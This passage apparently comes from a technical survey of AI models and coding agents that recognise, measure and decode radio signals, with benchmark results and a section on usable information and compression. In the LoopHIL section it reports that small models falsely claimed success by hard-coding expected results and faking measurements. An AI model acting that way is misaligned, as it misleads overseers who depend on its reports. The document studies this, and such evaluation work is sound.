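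One million samples make 62,500 tokens, which is too many for the next stage if the recording is long. For recordings of more than a million samples, LEMMO therefore compresses each million to 800 vectors. A set of learned queries then takes the question as input and extracts the relevant information from the signal. For recognition, LEMMO uses 16 queries, each producing one vector. The language model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B, receives only these 16 vectors as information about the signal.

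The recognition version of LEMMO learned from only 3,832 labelled recordings, each with four phrasings of its question. On the test set, it averaged 70.1% over four tasks, which were identifying modulations, kinds of jamming, wireless technologies and drones. The drone task is the clearest test on real signals. LEMMO identified ten types of drone or remote controller with 73.8% accuracy, from recordings of five million samples each. This task had only 40 test recordings, so the standard error is about seven percentage points. Some of the training and test recordings may come from the same device and session, which would make the task easier.

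MERLIN, an earlier model that Li and colleagues retrained for comparison, scored 41.9% on the drone recordings. It accepts at most 4,096 samples, or 0.08% of each recording, so the comparison mainly shows the value of a longer input. Li and colleagues also tested the effect of input length directly by asking LEMMO the same questions about excerpts of different lengths. As the excerpts grew from 4,000 to 4 million samples, LEMMO's score for facts such as the modulation rose from 42 to 68 out of 100, and its score for numbers such as start times rose from 13 to 35.

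A second version writes detailed descriptions. It uses 128 queries and was trained on 16,103 recordings, most of them simulated. Its overviews of whole scenes scored 45 out of 100 on both kinds of fact. Some facts can be worked out from the prompt, which states the centre frequency and duration. In one example, LEMMO correctly reported four complete 5G frames of 10 milliseconds each, but the prompt had already given the recording's length as 40 milliseconds. It also reported no users when there were three. In another example, it got everything right, including the number of users.

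The four general-purpose models in the test, including GPT-6 Luna and Gemini-3.5 Flash-Lite, averaged between 1.1% and 3.8% on recognition. Picking labels at random from each task's list would give about 9%. Scores below chance suggest that the models often failed to answer with a label from the list. The paper doesn't explain in what form they received the signals. Gemini did better than LEMMO on a multiple-choice test of finding where interference starts and stops in a short recording, scoring 56.7% to LEMMO's 46.7%.

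Han and colleagues found something similar with pictures. GPT-5 scored 61.0% on finding signal segments and 12.0% on naming modulations, so general models could apparently locate activity in a signal much better than they could identify it.

### Radio models without language

Another group of researchers keeps the large-scale pretraining but leaves out the language model. In *Radio-FM* (August 2026), Zhou, Xie and colleagues presented a family of models trained this way, the largest with 115 million parameters. They call it a foundation model, meaning that it learns general patterns from a large collection of data and others then adapt it to particular tasks.

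Radio-FM splits I and Q into separate sequences, with eight samples per token, and exchanges information between them in every layer. During pretraining, Zhou and colleagues hid 60% of the tokens, choosing them separately for I and Q. When an I value was hidden, the Q value from the same moment was often still visible, which encouraged the network to learn how the two are related. Hiding the same positions in both lowered later accuracy by about two points.

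Radio-FM was pretrained on about 20 million short signals from 15 datasets. Roughly half of the signals came from WiSig, a collection of recordings from WiFi transmitters. The model cannot answer a question in words. To use it, a researcher adds a small output layer for a fixed list of answers and trains it on labelled examples.

In tests on real transmitters, it was 91.6% accurate at identifying which of 150 WiFi devices had sent a signal, and 99.4% accurate for 100 aircraft transmitters. EMind, an earlier foundation model, scored 91.5% and 99.3%. The newer model's pretraining data included unlabeled recordings from the WiFi collection, so only the aircraft test used a dataset that was new to it. Where a benchmark had no official split, Zhou and colleagues divided the recordings at random, which can put near-duplicates in both the training and test sets, as in much WiFi sensing research.

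Accuracy still depended heavily on the number of labelled examples. With 100 per device, it was 92.3% on the aircraft and 52.0% on the WiFi devices. With ten, it fell to 24.1% and 11.8%. When all the labels were available, pretraining raised the largest model's average over the 15 test datasets from 74.6% to 77.8%.

### Comparing the inputs

The last column of the table gives results for different tasks, so the percentages do not rank the systems.

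| System | Input | What the input keeps | Main training data | Result on real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RF-GPT | Spectrogram | Strength over time and frequency, no phase | 120,000 simulated scenes, 625,000 question-answer pairs | 96% of coarse attributes in five scenes, names often wrong |
| Seeing Radio | Spectrogram, I and Q graph, or both | Phase for a short stretch, if the graph is included | 40,000 simulated images | Simulated tests only |
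| PReD | Four pictures | Strength and phase, at the resolution of the images | 1.33 million question-answer pairs | 69.4% on identifying transmitters, described in one passage as real |
| LEMMO | Raw IQ samples | Phase and relative amplitude, up to 8 million samples | 3,832 labelled recordings for recognition, after pretraining | 73.8% on ten drone types |
| Radio-FM | Raw IQ samples | Phase and relative amplitude, in short signals | 20 million unlabelled signals, then labels for each task | 91.6% on 150 WiFi transmitters |

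Raw samples preserve the most information, but turning the signal into a picture lets researchers reuse a vision encoder already trained on a huge number of images. An encoder for raw samples has to learn from radio data, as LEMMO's and Radio-FM's did. Li and colleagues did not run RF-GPT or PReD on their recordings, so their results don't show how much the raw input contributed.

### Why these models do not recover bits

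RF-GPT describes signals but does not decode them. Its spectrogram turns each block of 512 IQ samples, which contains 1,024 real numbers, into a column of 512 strengths and discards their phases. At the sample rate of 802.11a, a block lasts 25.6 microseconds, or more than six OFDM symbols, so each column blends several symbols. Even if a column covered exactly one symbol, it would not be enough to decode QPSK, because the four QPSK points have the same strength and differ only in phase.

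Zou and colleagues note that a signal can sometimes be reconstructed from strengths alone, up to one overall rotation. This requires enough redundancy, which spectrograms normally get from overlapping blocks, but RF-GPT's blocks do not overlap. The researchers did not intend to reconstruct the signal, and none of their tests involves recovering its contents.

LEMMO's input preserves the signal's phase, but its recognition version passes on only 16 vectors of 2,560 numbers each, or about 41,000 numbers. Five million samples of an 802.11a channel cover a quarter of a second, in which a transmitter at the top rate could send up to 13.5 million bits. The 16 vectors can hold the type of drone but not the contents of such a transmission. Radio-FM's standard output is even smaller, a single choice from a list.

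These models would also be too slow for a live receiver. RF-GPT takes about 0.4 seconds to produce a 64-token answer on an NVIDIA H200, a data-centre processor, and 100,000 symbols of 802.11a could arrive in that time. The delay matters much less for a stored recording, where a language model can also leave the samples in a file and write a program to process them.

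## Language models that analyse radio recordings by writing code (2025 onward)

A code agent is a language model that processes recordings by writing programs and reading only what they print. It needs no encoder, and unlike RF-GPT or LEMMO, it doesn't have to compress the signal into a limited number of tokens. But it must choose the right calculations and detect when a result is wrong.

### From an unlabelled file to a verified packet

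If an agent receives a file with no description and the "Ode to Joy" packet somewhere in it, it first has to guess how the file stores its numbers. Recorders commonly use 8-bit integers, 16-bit integers or 32-bit floating-point numbers, with I and Q alternating. The agent can usually detect a wrong guess with simple statistics. For example, if it reads 16-bit integers as floating-point numbers, neighbouring values differ by many powers of ten. With the right format, I and Q have about the same spread, and the power jumps where the packet starts. Swapping I and Q is harder to notice because it leaves the power unchanged, but it mirrors the spectrum, so decoding fails several steps later.

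Next, the agent has to work out what kind of signal it is. The cyclic prefix of an OFDM signal shows up when the agent compares the recording x with itself at a delay of d samples:

C(d) = |Σ conj(x[n]) x[n + d]| / Σ |x[n]|²

where conj is the complex conjugate. In 802.11a data symbols, 16 of every 80 samples match the samples 64 places later. Without noise, C(64) is therefore about 0.2, while at most other delays C is close to zero. The matches recur every 80 samples, which gives the length of the whole symbol.

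*Decoding IEEE 802.11ah* describes how the engineer Daniel Estévez used this kind of analysis to identify a baby monitor's signal. The signal was about 2 MHz wide, with subcarriers 31.25 kHz apart and a prefix a quarter as long as the rest of the symbol. These values pointed to 802.11ah, a version of WiFi for the 800 and 900 MHz bands, and the packet layout confirmed it. Estévez then wrote a decoder from scratch.

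The sample rate was essential. This signal has the same 64-sample symbol and 16-sample prefix as 802.11a but runs ten times slower. A file of bare samples doesn't include the sample rate, so an agent given only the file would have to tell the two standards apart by their packet layouts.

Once the agent has a candidate standard, it can follow the ordinary receive chain. The table shows where it needs outside knowledge.

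| Step | What the agent has to know | Sign that the step worked |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the file | Common sample formats | I and Q have similar spread, and packets stand out |
| Identifying the standard | Symbol and prefix lengths of known standards | The known preamble matches |
| Synchronising | The preamble's two patterns | Two sharp peaks 64 samples apart |
| Equalising | Training values and pilots | The points form tight clusters |
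| Reading the SIGNAL symbol | Its code and field layout | The parity bit is right and the length is plausible |
| Recovering the data bits | Bit labels, interleaving, puncturing, code and scrambler | The nine service bits not used to set the descrambler are zero |
| Checking the packet | The checksum formula and bit order | An exact match |

Most of this knowledge is hard to infer from the recording, so the agent has to draw on its training, look it up or use a library that contains it. MathWorks' *802.11ah reception* lists ready-made functions for most of the steps, from packet detection to descrambling. With such a library, the agent mainly has to call the right functions with the right settings.

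The checksum makes correct decoding easy to verify. It has 32 bits, so a wrongly decoded packet passes by chance about once in 4.3 billion attempts. An agent that is unsure about ten yes-or-no choices, such as whether I and Q are swapped, can try all 1,024 combinations, and the chance that any wrong one passes is about 1 in 4 million. The check requires no labels or knowledge of the message, and it works on encrypted packets because the sender computes the checksum after encryption.

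A failed checksum doesn't reveal the cause, since one wrong setting produces the same failure as ten. The intermediate signs in the table help locate the fault. OpenOFDM includes a test script with a similar purpose, which compares its hardware decoder with a Python decoder after every step.

### EMRB: measuring signals in raw recordings

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *EMRB*, tested 14 language models on the measurement part of this work. Their benchmark has 200 problems, each with a simulated recording, 1.6 or 3.3 milliseconds long, of a 20 MHz band containing two to seven signals. The 11 signal types include QPSK, 16-QAM, FM, OFDM and radar chirps, which sweep steadily across a range of frequencies. None of the problems requires decoding a WiFi packet.

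The prompt gives the file format, the sample rate and the questions. A model can then write and run Python code over up to 15 turns before it submits its answers, which fixed scripts score without the help of another language model. The problems are evenly divided among five levels:

1. Basic measurement, such as the frequency and power of each signal.
2. Choice of method, such as which of three definitions of bandwidth to use.
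3. Communication theory, such as the bit rate and error margin of a link.
4. Analysis of three to five signals in one band, without a list of what is there.
5. System design with six or seven signals, some of them overlapping. The model has to list the signals, separate some of them and design a new OFDM link.

The table gives the scores in per cent.

| Model | Average | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
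|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9 | 95.8 | 86.0 | 93.2 | 84.8 | 34.5 |
| Grok-4.5 | 77.8 | 93.4 | 86.4 | 92.3 | 77.2 | 39.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70.3 | 84.0 | 88.7 | 88.3 | 70.0 | 20.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.8 | 92.9 | 83.8 | 73.7 | 58.6 | 20.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.6 | 91.5 | 82.6 | 80.2 | 58.1 | 15.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.5 | 91.7 | 79.6 | 57.8 | 63.4 | 34.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.6 | 90.8 | 77.9 | 72.8 | 52.7 | 18.7 |
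| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.2 | 91.9 | 46.3 | 72.6 | 47.2 | 28.3 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 56.9 | 87.7 | 62.5 | 71.2 | 43.2 | 19.8 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 56.8 | 83.7 | 72.0 | 59.4 | 52.9 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 56.4 | 91.2 | 65.1 | 67.5 | 41.8 | 16.5 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 52.2 | 75.2 | 79.6 | 53.5 | 36.1 | 16.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 50.6 | 66.4 | 79.7 | 48.6 | 45.9 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.1 | 52.5 | 22.7 | 31.2 | 11.7 | 2.4 |
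| Mean | 60.0 | 84.9 | 72.3 | 68.7 | 53.1 | 21.2 |

The level 1 scores overstate the models' ability, because the prompt already gives the number of signals and their approximate frequencies. Zhang and colleagues calculate that only 39 of the 100 points require measuring the samples. On those points, the models scored between 18.7% and 92.9%.

Models failed more often because they assigned a measurement to the wrong signal or built on an earlier mistake than because they didn't know a formula, which was rare. For example, the capacity of a link, the highest rate at which it can carry data without errors, is given by a textbook formula, B log₂(1 + SNR) for bandwidth B. Yet questions about capacity had the lowest average score at level 4, at 43%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of extracting the right bandwidth and noise from a crowded band.

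At level 5, a model can lose many points by missing one signal. In one question, it must design a filter to extract a signal that overlaps a stronger one. Of 560 attempts, 527 scored zero, and in 390 of these the model had reported the two signals as one. Only 19 designs reached the performance check. In all 19, the model gave the wrong figure for how much of the signal the filter kept, although a few lines of code could have calculated it.

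The recordings contain most of the answers. Zhang and colleagues wrote a conventional program of about 1,000 lines that read only the samples and the question. It scored 75.7% at level 5, compared with 39.8% for the best model. The comparison somewhat favours the program, because its writers knew in advance what kinds of signal and question to expect.

The task closest to decoding was to recover 32 symbols from a signal that a radar chirp had crossed. All 560 attempts scored zero, though an independent decoder recovered the symbols perfectly in 34 of 40 problems. Without a checksum, a model could not confirm that it had the right symbols, and the spread of the recovered points would have given only a rough indication.

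Of the 503 answers that the scoring program could read, 408 contained only four distinct values. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models failed to recover the real constellation points and filled in textbook ones instead. That is plausible, but the signal in the examples they describe is QPSK, and a receiver that makes hard decisions on QPSK also outputs only four values. Some of the answers may therefore be genuine attempts that used the wrong timing or frequency.

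The benchmark is easier than field work because its signals have noise but no echoes or hardware flaws, and each is at least 18 dB above the noise in its own band. Zhang and colleagues had no human experts to compare the models with, and the models were no longer the newest by late 2026.

### How much the surrounding software matters

Some of the low scores reflect how a model approached the task. In one problem, Gemini 3.5 Flash ran code twice without getting a measurement, and the second run ended in an error. It then guessed a symbol rate nearly three times too high and stopped with 13 turns unused, scoring 47%.

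Zhang and colleagues also built ReconPilot, which adds two fixed steps to the model's own analysis. Before the model starts, a script lists the frequency regions that contain power, but not how many signals each contains. At the end, the model has to review its answers for gaps and contradictions. With ReconPilot, Gemini ran code 13 times on the same problem, recovered from six errors and scored 85.9%.

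Over the whole benchmark, ReconPilot raised Gemini's score from 57.2% to 74.8% and DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 56.4% to 70.4%. GPT-5.5, which started with the highest score, gained the least, rising from 78.9% to 82.7%. Gemini scored 70.2% with only the review and 68.8% with only the list of regions. At level 5, however, using the list without the review lowered its score from 28.3% to 11.0%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the list made the model more likely to report signals it could not separate, with no later step to catch the mistake.

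*SignalLLM* (Ke, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that breaks a task into steps, searches for background information and then chooses a method. It can write code, interpret plots or train a separate network. For modulation recognition, it converted the signals into spectrograms and fine-tuned a pretrained image network. On a public simulated dataset with 11 modulations, its accuracy was 80.4% at an SNR of 0 dB and 84.0% at 16 dB, compared with 65.4% and 71.0% for the better of two specialised networks.

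All the networks in that test had only 20 passes through the training data, so the result may be due more to the advantage of a pretrained network under that limit than to the agent's planning.

In radar detection, the agent computed features of the signal, plotted them and asked GPT-4o whether a target was present, giving it one example of a target and one of sea clutter. Its accuracy on three datasets was 88.4%, 93.4% and 97.4%. This was 0.6 to 2 percentage points better than the best hand-designed detector, which was trained on 30% of the data.

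The other three tasks were recognising activities from a phone's motion sensors, compressing text and tuning the settings of a radar detector. The agent outperformed its baselines on these too, apart from one tie. None of the five tasks involved recovering bits from a radio signal. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that the agent does not yet do consistently well across varied and difficult problems.

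### Generating signals that commercial receivers can decode

In *From Intent to Air*, Lei, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested the reverse task with RadioMaster, a system that turns a written request into a WiFi or Bluetooth signal and a script that transmits it from a software radio. Several language-model agents divide the work and consult a library of standards and hardware manuals. Before the radio transmits the signal, a simulated receiver tries to decode it and reports any errors to the agents.

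The benchmark has 1,000 knowledge questions, 400 tasks with explicit requirements and 200 harder tasks with vague requests or tight hardware limits. A task counts as a full success only if an ordinary WiFi adapter or smartphone decodes the transmission. The table gives the percentage of tasks that passed each stage.

| System and tasks | Script runs | Radio accepts it | Receiver decodes the signal |
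|---|---|---|---|
| RadioMaster, 400 explicit tasks | 88 | 85 | 79 |
| RadioMaster, 200 harder tasks | 79 | 77 | 67 |
| Without the simulated receiver, explicit tasks | 80 | 78 | 36 |
| Without the simulated receiver, harder tasks | 78 | 76 | 23 |
| Language model alone, explicit tasks | 24 | 24 | 1 |
| Language model alone, harder tasks | 26 | 22 | 1 |

Removing the simulated receiver had little effect on whether the scripts ran, but it cut the share of decodable signals by more than half. A script that generates radio signals can run without errors and still get one field of the packet wrong, so the agents need some way to detect such mistakes.

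Lei and colleagues also tested the coding tools Codex and Claude Code with access to MATLAB's WiFi and Bluetooth libraries. For the explicit tasks, 41% of Codex's scripts ran, but receivers decoded at most 2% of either tool's signals. Both tools ran on Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, as RadioMaster did, so the test does not show how well they work with the OpenAI and Anthropic models they normally use.

An agent that succeeds at this task might still be unable to decode an unknown recording, because when it transmits, it chooses every setting itself and the commercial receiver handles the distortion the signal picks up over the air.

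### Newer models with real radios

Shah, Sara and colleagues (2026), in *LoopHIL*, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI control of real radios, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. There were four tasks:

- Transmit a plain carrier and record it.
- Send packets by switching a carrier on and off, then decode 100 of them from the recording.
- Do the same with a backscatter tag, a low-power device that signals by changing how it reflects another transmitter's carrier.
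- Make the tag's packets readable by a commercial receiver chip.

Each model tried every task once in its company's own coding tool, with the hardware attached, and again through LoopHIL, which provides expert notes, tested functions for operating the equipment, and a series of checks that identify the faulty device. The researchers then verified every result independently.

With the ordinary coding tools, the models completed 13 of 24 runs. Five of the six models decoded the on-off packets, three completed the backscatter task, and only Opus 5.5 got the commercial chip to accept the tag's packets. The agents decoded real recordings with their own programs, but the prompt gave them the frequency, bit rate, modulation and message, so they had much less to work out than with an unlabelled file.

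LoopHIL raised the total to 19 of 24, and five of the six models completed the hardest task. Each model ran only once per condition, so differences between individual models could easily be due to chance.

The two smallest models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, often falsely reported success, seven times with the ordinary tools and four times with LoopHIL. In some cases they wrote the expected result into the program or generated the "measurement" in software. When an agent reports its own result, a valid checksum doesn't prove that the packet is real, because the agent can compute one for an invented packet. Shah and colleagues therefore decoded the agents' recordings with their own software, and for the hardest task compared the agent's log with the chip's output.

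A check can also be too lenient, as when LoopHIL's own decoder tolerated larger timing errors than the commercial chip did. When the researchers asked the agents to reduce the tag's power use as well, the completion rate for the hardest task with LoopHIL fell from 83% to 17%. Some changes passed LoopHIL's checks but could make the packets unreadable to the chip, and the extra work took time.

Radio hobbyists report quick successes with well-documented formats. *SDR# VDK*, a 2026 post on a hobbyist site, describes a kit that helps coding agents write add-ons for a popular receiver program. One user got a decoder for aircraft data messages from a single prompt to Claude. Another got a working decoder for radioteletype, an old text format, in 15 minutes. The kit's developer had ChatGPT build a digital radio receiver in about 20 minutes. The post gives no error rates, and the developer warns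 that the code still needs testing.

The digital voice project FreeDV used Claude Code to translate one of its modems from Python into C. According to FreeDV's *David March 2026* (2026), the project held the C version to the same quality standards as the Python original and adapted the original's automated tests to check it. The developers could get the correct answers from the original, so they did not have to rely on reading the code.

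Agents have also begun to work with live signals. *AI agents now steer SETI's telescope hunt for alien signals* (Rojas, 2026) reports that agents at the Allen Telescope Array in California can point the telescope, correct its data and run detection models on incoming data after a single plain-language request.

### Code or a trained encoder

The clearest advantage of writing code is that it requires no labelled recordings. RF-GPT and LEMMO learned from labelled examples, whereas a code agent relies on published standards and existing software. It can also do exact calculations on every sample, including its phase, so it can in principle recover bits that those two models cannot.

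The encoder is faster for a single question. RF-GPT answers in under half a second, while the completed LoopHIL runs with ordinary coding tools took a median of 286 seconds and cost $0.39. But the agent has to write its program only once. The program can then process further recordings of the same kind without the language model, whereas an encoder has to run again for each one. An efficient version of the program can keep up with a live signal.

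Zhang and colleagues did not test RF-GPT or similar models on their benchmark, so the scores do not show which method is more accurate. That probably depends on the task. Frequencies, symbol rates and packet contents follow from known formulas, which suits code. Nobody has an exact formula for telling two units of the same transmitter apart by their hardware flaws, so a trained network is the natural choice for that task. An agent that writes code could train one itself if it had labelled examples.

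Signals without a published standard are harder for a code agent. It can still measure the bandwidth, the symbol rate and any repeating preamble, but it has to infer the scrambling, interleaving and error-correcting code. An encoder can learn to recognise such a signal from labelled examples even if nobody knows how to decode it, as LEMMO did with different types of drone.

If the unknown format includes a checksum, an agent can look for it by trying common formulas on many packets. A wrong 16-bit formula matches about one random packet in 65,536, so a formula that fits several different packets is almost certainly right, and so are the bits it covers. Without a checksum, the agent has to rely on weaker evidence, such as readable text or a counter that rises by one with each packet. If the contents are also encrypted, that evidence may be missing too, and the agent may be unable to tell correct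 bits from wrong ones.

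## What makes a kind of data usable by a model

Networks have learned to recover bits, identify transmitters and locate people from radio measurements, although nobody can read a message from a list of IQ samples. This suggests that a network can use any data that carries information about what it has to predict, whether or not a person can make sense of the data. The claim holds only if the information survives in the samples, training has a measure of success, the network can learn the structure, and the computation is practical.

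Even then, the claim is only that someone could train a network to use the data, not that an existing general-purpose model can. Most of the radio results involve networks trained for the task, so the evidence about existing models comes largely from other kinds of data, and it is mixed.

### Information that survives in the samples

The mutual information I(M; Y) between a message M and a recording Y is the average number of bits by which the recording reduces uncertainty about the message. Suppose a program computes Z from Y and has no other access to M. The data-processing inequality then says that

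I(M; Z) ≤ I(M; Y)

Processing can keep the information about M or lose some of it, but cannot add any. A Fourier transform keeps all of it, because an inverse transform recovers the samples exactly. A spectrogram keeps only the strength of a QPSK point, which loses both of the point's bits, so no network of any size can recover them.

The limit also applies to the recording. If someone records the "Ode to Joy" packet through a sharp filter 10 MHz wide, half the width of the channel, at most 30 of the 48 data subcarriers get through. Over the packet's six symbols, these carry 720 coded bits, too few to determine 800 random message bits. A language model might still fill gaps in a familiar poem, but the missing text would come from its training, not from the recording.

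Human readability plays no part in this inequality, and neither does effort. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted encrypted messages. They have high mutual information with the sender's plans, but are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them. The paper therefore proposes a measure that depends on a family V of models:

I_V(Y → M) = H_V(M) − H_V(M | Y)

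H_V(M | Y) is the lowest average cross-entropy that any model in the family V can reach when it receives Y, and H_V(M) is the lowest it can reach without Y. If V includes every possible model, the difference H_V(M) − H_V(M | Y) equals ordinary mutual information.

Processing can increase usable information. Equalisation, for example, adds no information about the bits, but even a very small network can read the bits from equalised points. The data-processing inequality still holds, as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, because the processing only makes existing information easier to use. The 2020 paper less accurately describes such gains as invalidating the inequality.

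### A measure of success

Labelled training examples are unusually easy to get for radio, because public standards let simulators and ordinary receivers produce them. This advantage also depends on what the model is trained to predict. The same WiFi signal carries information about the people in a room, but no standard specifies how a person reflects radio waves. So researchers had to get labelled examples by filming people or asking them to walk past the antennas, which takes much more work.

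A model can also learn from unlabelled recordings by predicting parts that researchers have hidden, as LEMMO's encoder did. Training can work with only a score for the result, but the model may then use data that nobody intended to supply.

Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe a case of this in hardware. Layzell wanted a circuit that oscillated steadily at 25 kHz without the capacitors that engineers normally use for timing. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly alters designs and keeps the better ones, connected ten transistors through a grid of programmable switches. A computer measured each real circuit 20 times over 2 milliseconds. If the output frequency was above 60 Hz, the score was

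a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

where a is the output's average amplitude, f its average frequency, f_min and f_max the lowest and highest frequencies measured, and k a constant. Below 60 Hz the score was just a. Transistors rarely start oscillating by chance, so Layzell rewarded amplitude even when the output was noise, to give the search somewhere to start.

Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They had apparently amplified radio signals from nearby computers, which were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score. The metal tracks of the circuit board served as an aerial. Nobody had designed a radio input or given the algorithm any information about such signals.

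These circuits show that a search can exploit any physical effect within reach that raises the score, although they did not extract a message and so are not receivers in the way the WiFi systems are. The results were also fragile. Replacing the transistors of a typical oscillator with nominally identical ones changed its frequency by as much as 30%, and some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. WiFi sensing networks that fail when someone moves the router have a similar weakness, because they too depend on accidental features of one setting.

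### Learnable structure and affordable computation

A model can fail to learn even when the data contains enough information and the score is clear, as random codes, long parities and encryption show. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure, called epiplexity, of the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, separate from everything that looks random to that learner. High epiplexity doesn't guarantee that data is useful for a particular task, because the measure doesn't account for which tasks the structure helps with.

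How hard it is to learn from data depends heavily on how the data enters the model. Bytes are the most general option because every file consists of them. A model that reads bytes could in principle accept IQ recordings, photographs and text without a separate encoder for each. But one second of a WiFi channel takes up 80 million bytes, far too many for a standard transformer to compare each one with every other.

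Even with text, reading data in a rawer form takes noticeably more computation. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared transformers that read single bytes with transformers that read subwords, which average about four bytes. The byte models predicted text better when both had the same number of parameters, but the subword models did better when both had the same amount of training computation. Reading bytes helped most on tasks that depend on individual letters. At 3 billion parameters, the byte model scored 99.9% on a test of manipulating words, compared with 80.8% for the subword model. On a test of reading text in images, it scored 42.4%, compared with 34.7%, though it still used a separate image encoder.

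Byte models have become practical for text. *Bolmo* (2025) converts existing subword models into byte models that match or beat leading open subword models at 1 and 7 billion parameters.

There is much less evidence for mixed data. Furfaro (2026), in *Kairos*, presents a design that represents text, images, audio, video, laser scans and robot control signals with one vocabulary of 290 entries. So far the design has been tested only on memorising a single sentence of 440 bytes, and Furfaro states that the tests do not measure generalisation or training on several kinds of data. Even this design supplements the plain bytes with markers for the type of data and the ends of image rows, and with a separate label that distinguishes, for example, the high-order byte of an audio sample from the low-order one.

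### A text model with a few new weights

If training on text teaches a model general ways to process sequences, some of that skill might transfer to data without words. Lu, Abbeel and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 in *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021). They froze the attention and feedforward layers, which do nearly all the computation, and trained a new input layer, a new output layer, the position information and the scaling factors inside the network. For small photographs, they trained about 106,000 of 124 million weights, or 0.086%.

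The table gives accuracy in per cent. In the "matched" column, the frozen weights are random but have the same mean and spread in each layer as GPT-2's.

| Task | Text-trained | Random | Random, matched | Image-trained | Fully trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall a 1,000-bit string from a half-masked copy | 100 | 75.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Exclusive-or of two 5-bit strings | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
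| Evaluate nested list operations | 38.4 | 34.3 | 37.4 | 37.4 | 38 |
| Handwritten digits | 98.0 | 91.7 | 97.2 | 97.8 | 99.1 |
| Small photographs, 10 classes | 68.2 | 61.7 | 56.5 | 72.5 | 70.3 |
| The same photographs in grey, one pixel at a time | 38.6 | 36.1 | 33.1 | 43.0 | 42 |
| Protein folds, 1,195 classes | 12.7 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 7.5 | 9 |

Weights trained on text beat ordinary random weights on every task except exclusive-or, where both were perfect. But random weights of a suitable scale, shown in the matched column, recovered all of the gain on recall, most of it on lists and digits, and half of it on proteins. They did worse than ordinary random weights only on the photographs. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from well-scaled weights rather than from the transfer of anything GPT-2 had learned about sequences.

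The last column is also a modest standard for comparison, because several of its figures come from smaller networks. Lu and colleagues found large transformers hard to train on such small datasets. On the colour photographs, GPT-2 reached 25% accuracy when only the output layer was trained, and 80.0% when more of the model was trained, including the feedforward layers and the last attention layer. The frozen model was therefore not much use for photographs until training had adapted it.

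*Borrowed Geometry* (2026) repeats the idea with six frozen layers of Gemma 4 31B, a much larger model from Google, and 113,000 trained weights around them. On an associative-recall task, which requires returning the item stored with a given one, the frozen layers got 5% of bits wrong at the longest length. A transformer with 6.4 million weights, trained from scratch, got 44% wrong, which is close to guessing. But the small transformer did as well or better on other tasks, including copying and matching brackets. So pretraining on text can help with non-text data, but the benefit varies widely by task.

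### Compressing pictures and speech with a text model

Lu and colleagues still trained new input and output layers, but Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, trained nothing on the new data. They relied on the fact that any predictor can serve as a compressor. If a model assigns probability p to the next symbol, a method called arithmetic coding can store that symbol in about −log₂ p bits. A symbol assigned a probability of 50% takes one bit, and one assigned 1% takes 6.6.

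They cut grey image patches and recorded speech into pieces of 2,048 bytes and halved each byte's value to turn it into a text character. They stored the lost bit separately and included it in the compressed size. Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model trained mainly on text, therefore received a picture as a string of meaningless characters. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of the original, so lower is better.

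| Compressor | Wikipedia text | Images | Speech | Random data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNG, made for images | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 100.0 |
| FLAC, made for audio | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 107.8 |
| LZMA2, general-purpose | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 100.0 |
| Transformer trained on Wikipedia, 3.2 million weights | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 224.0 |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion | 11.3 | 62.2 | 24.9 | 108.8 |
| Chinchilla, 7 billion | 10.2 | 54.7 | 23.6 | 101.6 |
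| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 100.8 |

(The paper's abstract gives lower figures for the largest model, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech.)

The largest Chinchilla model compressed both images and speech better than the specialised formats did. This comparison leaves out the size of the model, about 140 gigabytes for 1 gigabyte of data, so the model is impractical as a compressor. The result is still strong evidence that an existing text model can find patterns in unfamiliar data from the earlier part of each piece, with no change to its weights.

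However, the patterns may be simple. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, and a model can use that without identifying anything in the picture. Delétang and colleagues had the largest Chinchilla model complete half-finished images. The results were incoherent, though less noisy than those generated with gzip, a standard compressor.

Scale also mattered, as the small transformer trained on Wikipedia more than doubled the size of images and speech when used to compress them. *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (2024) trained small transformers directly on the bytes of text, images and audio. They beat FLAC on audio, compressing a different audio collection to 49% of its size, compared with 54% for FLAC. They did not beat standard compressors on any type of data missing from their training. According to *LUMI* (2026), even a large text model needs an added interface to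 compress images. The interface turns pixels into tokens and the model's output into exact probabilities for pixel values.

### Taking the language model out

Many forecasting systems for numerical data, such as electricity use, contain a pretrained language model. A trained encoder turns stretches of the data into vectors, the language model processes them, and a trained output layer makes the forecast. LEMMO feeds radio signals to its language model in a similar way. Good results from such a system don't show that the language model contributed anything, because the trained encoder and output layer may be able to produce them without it.

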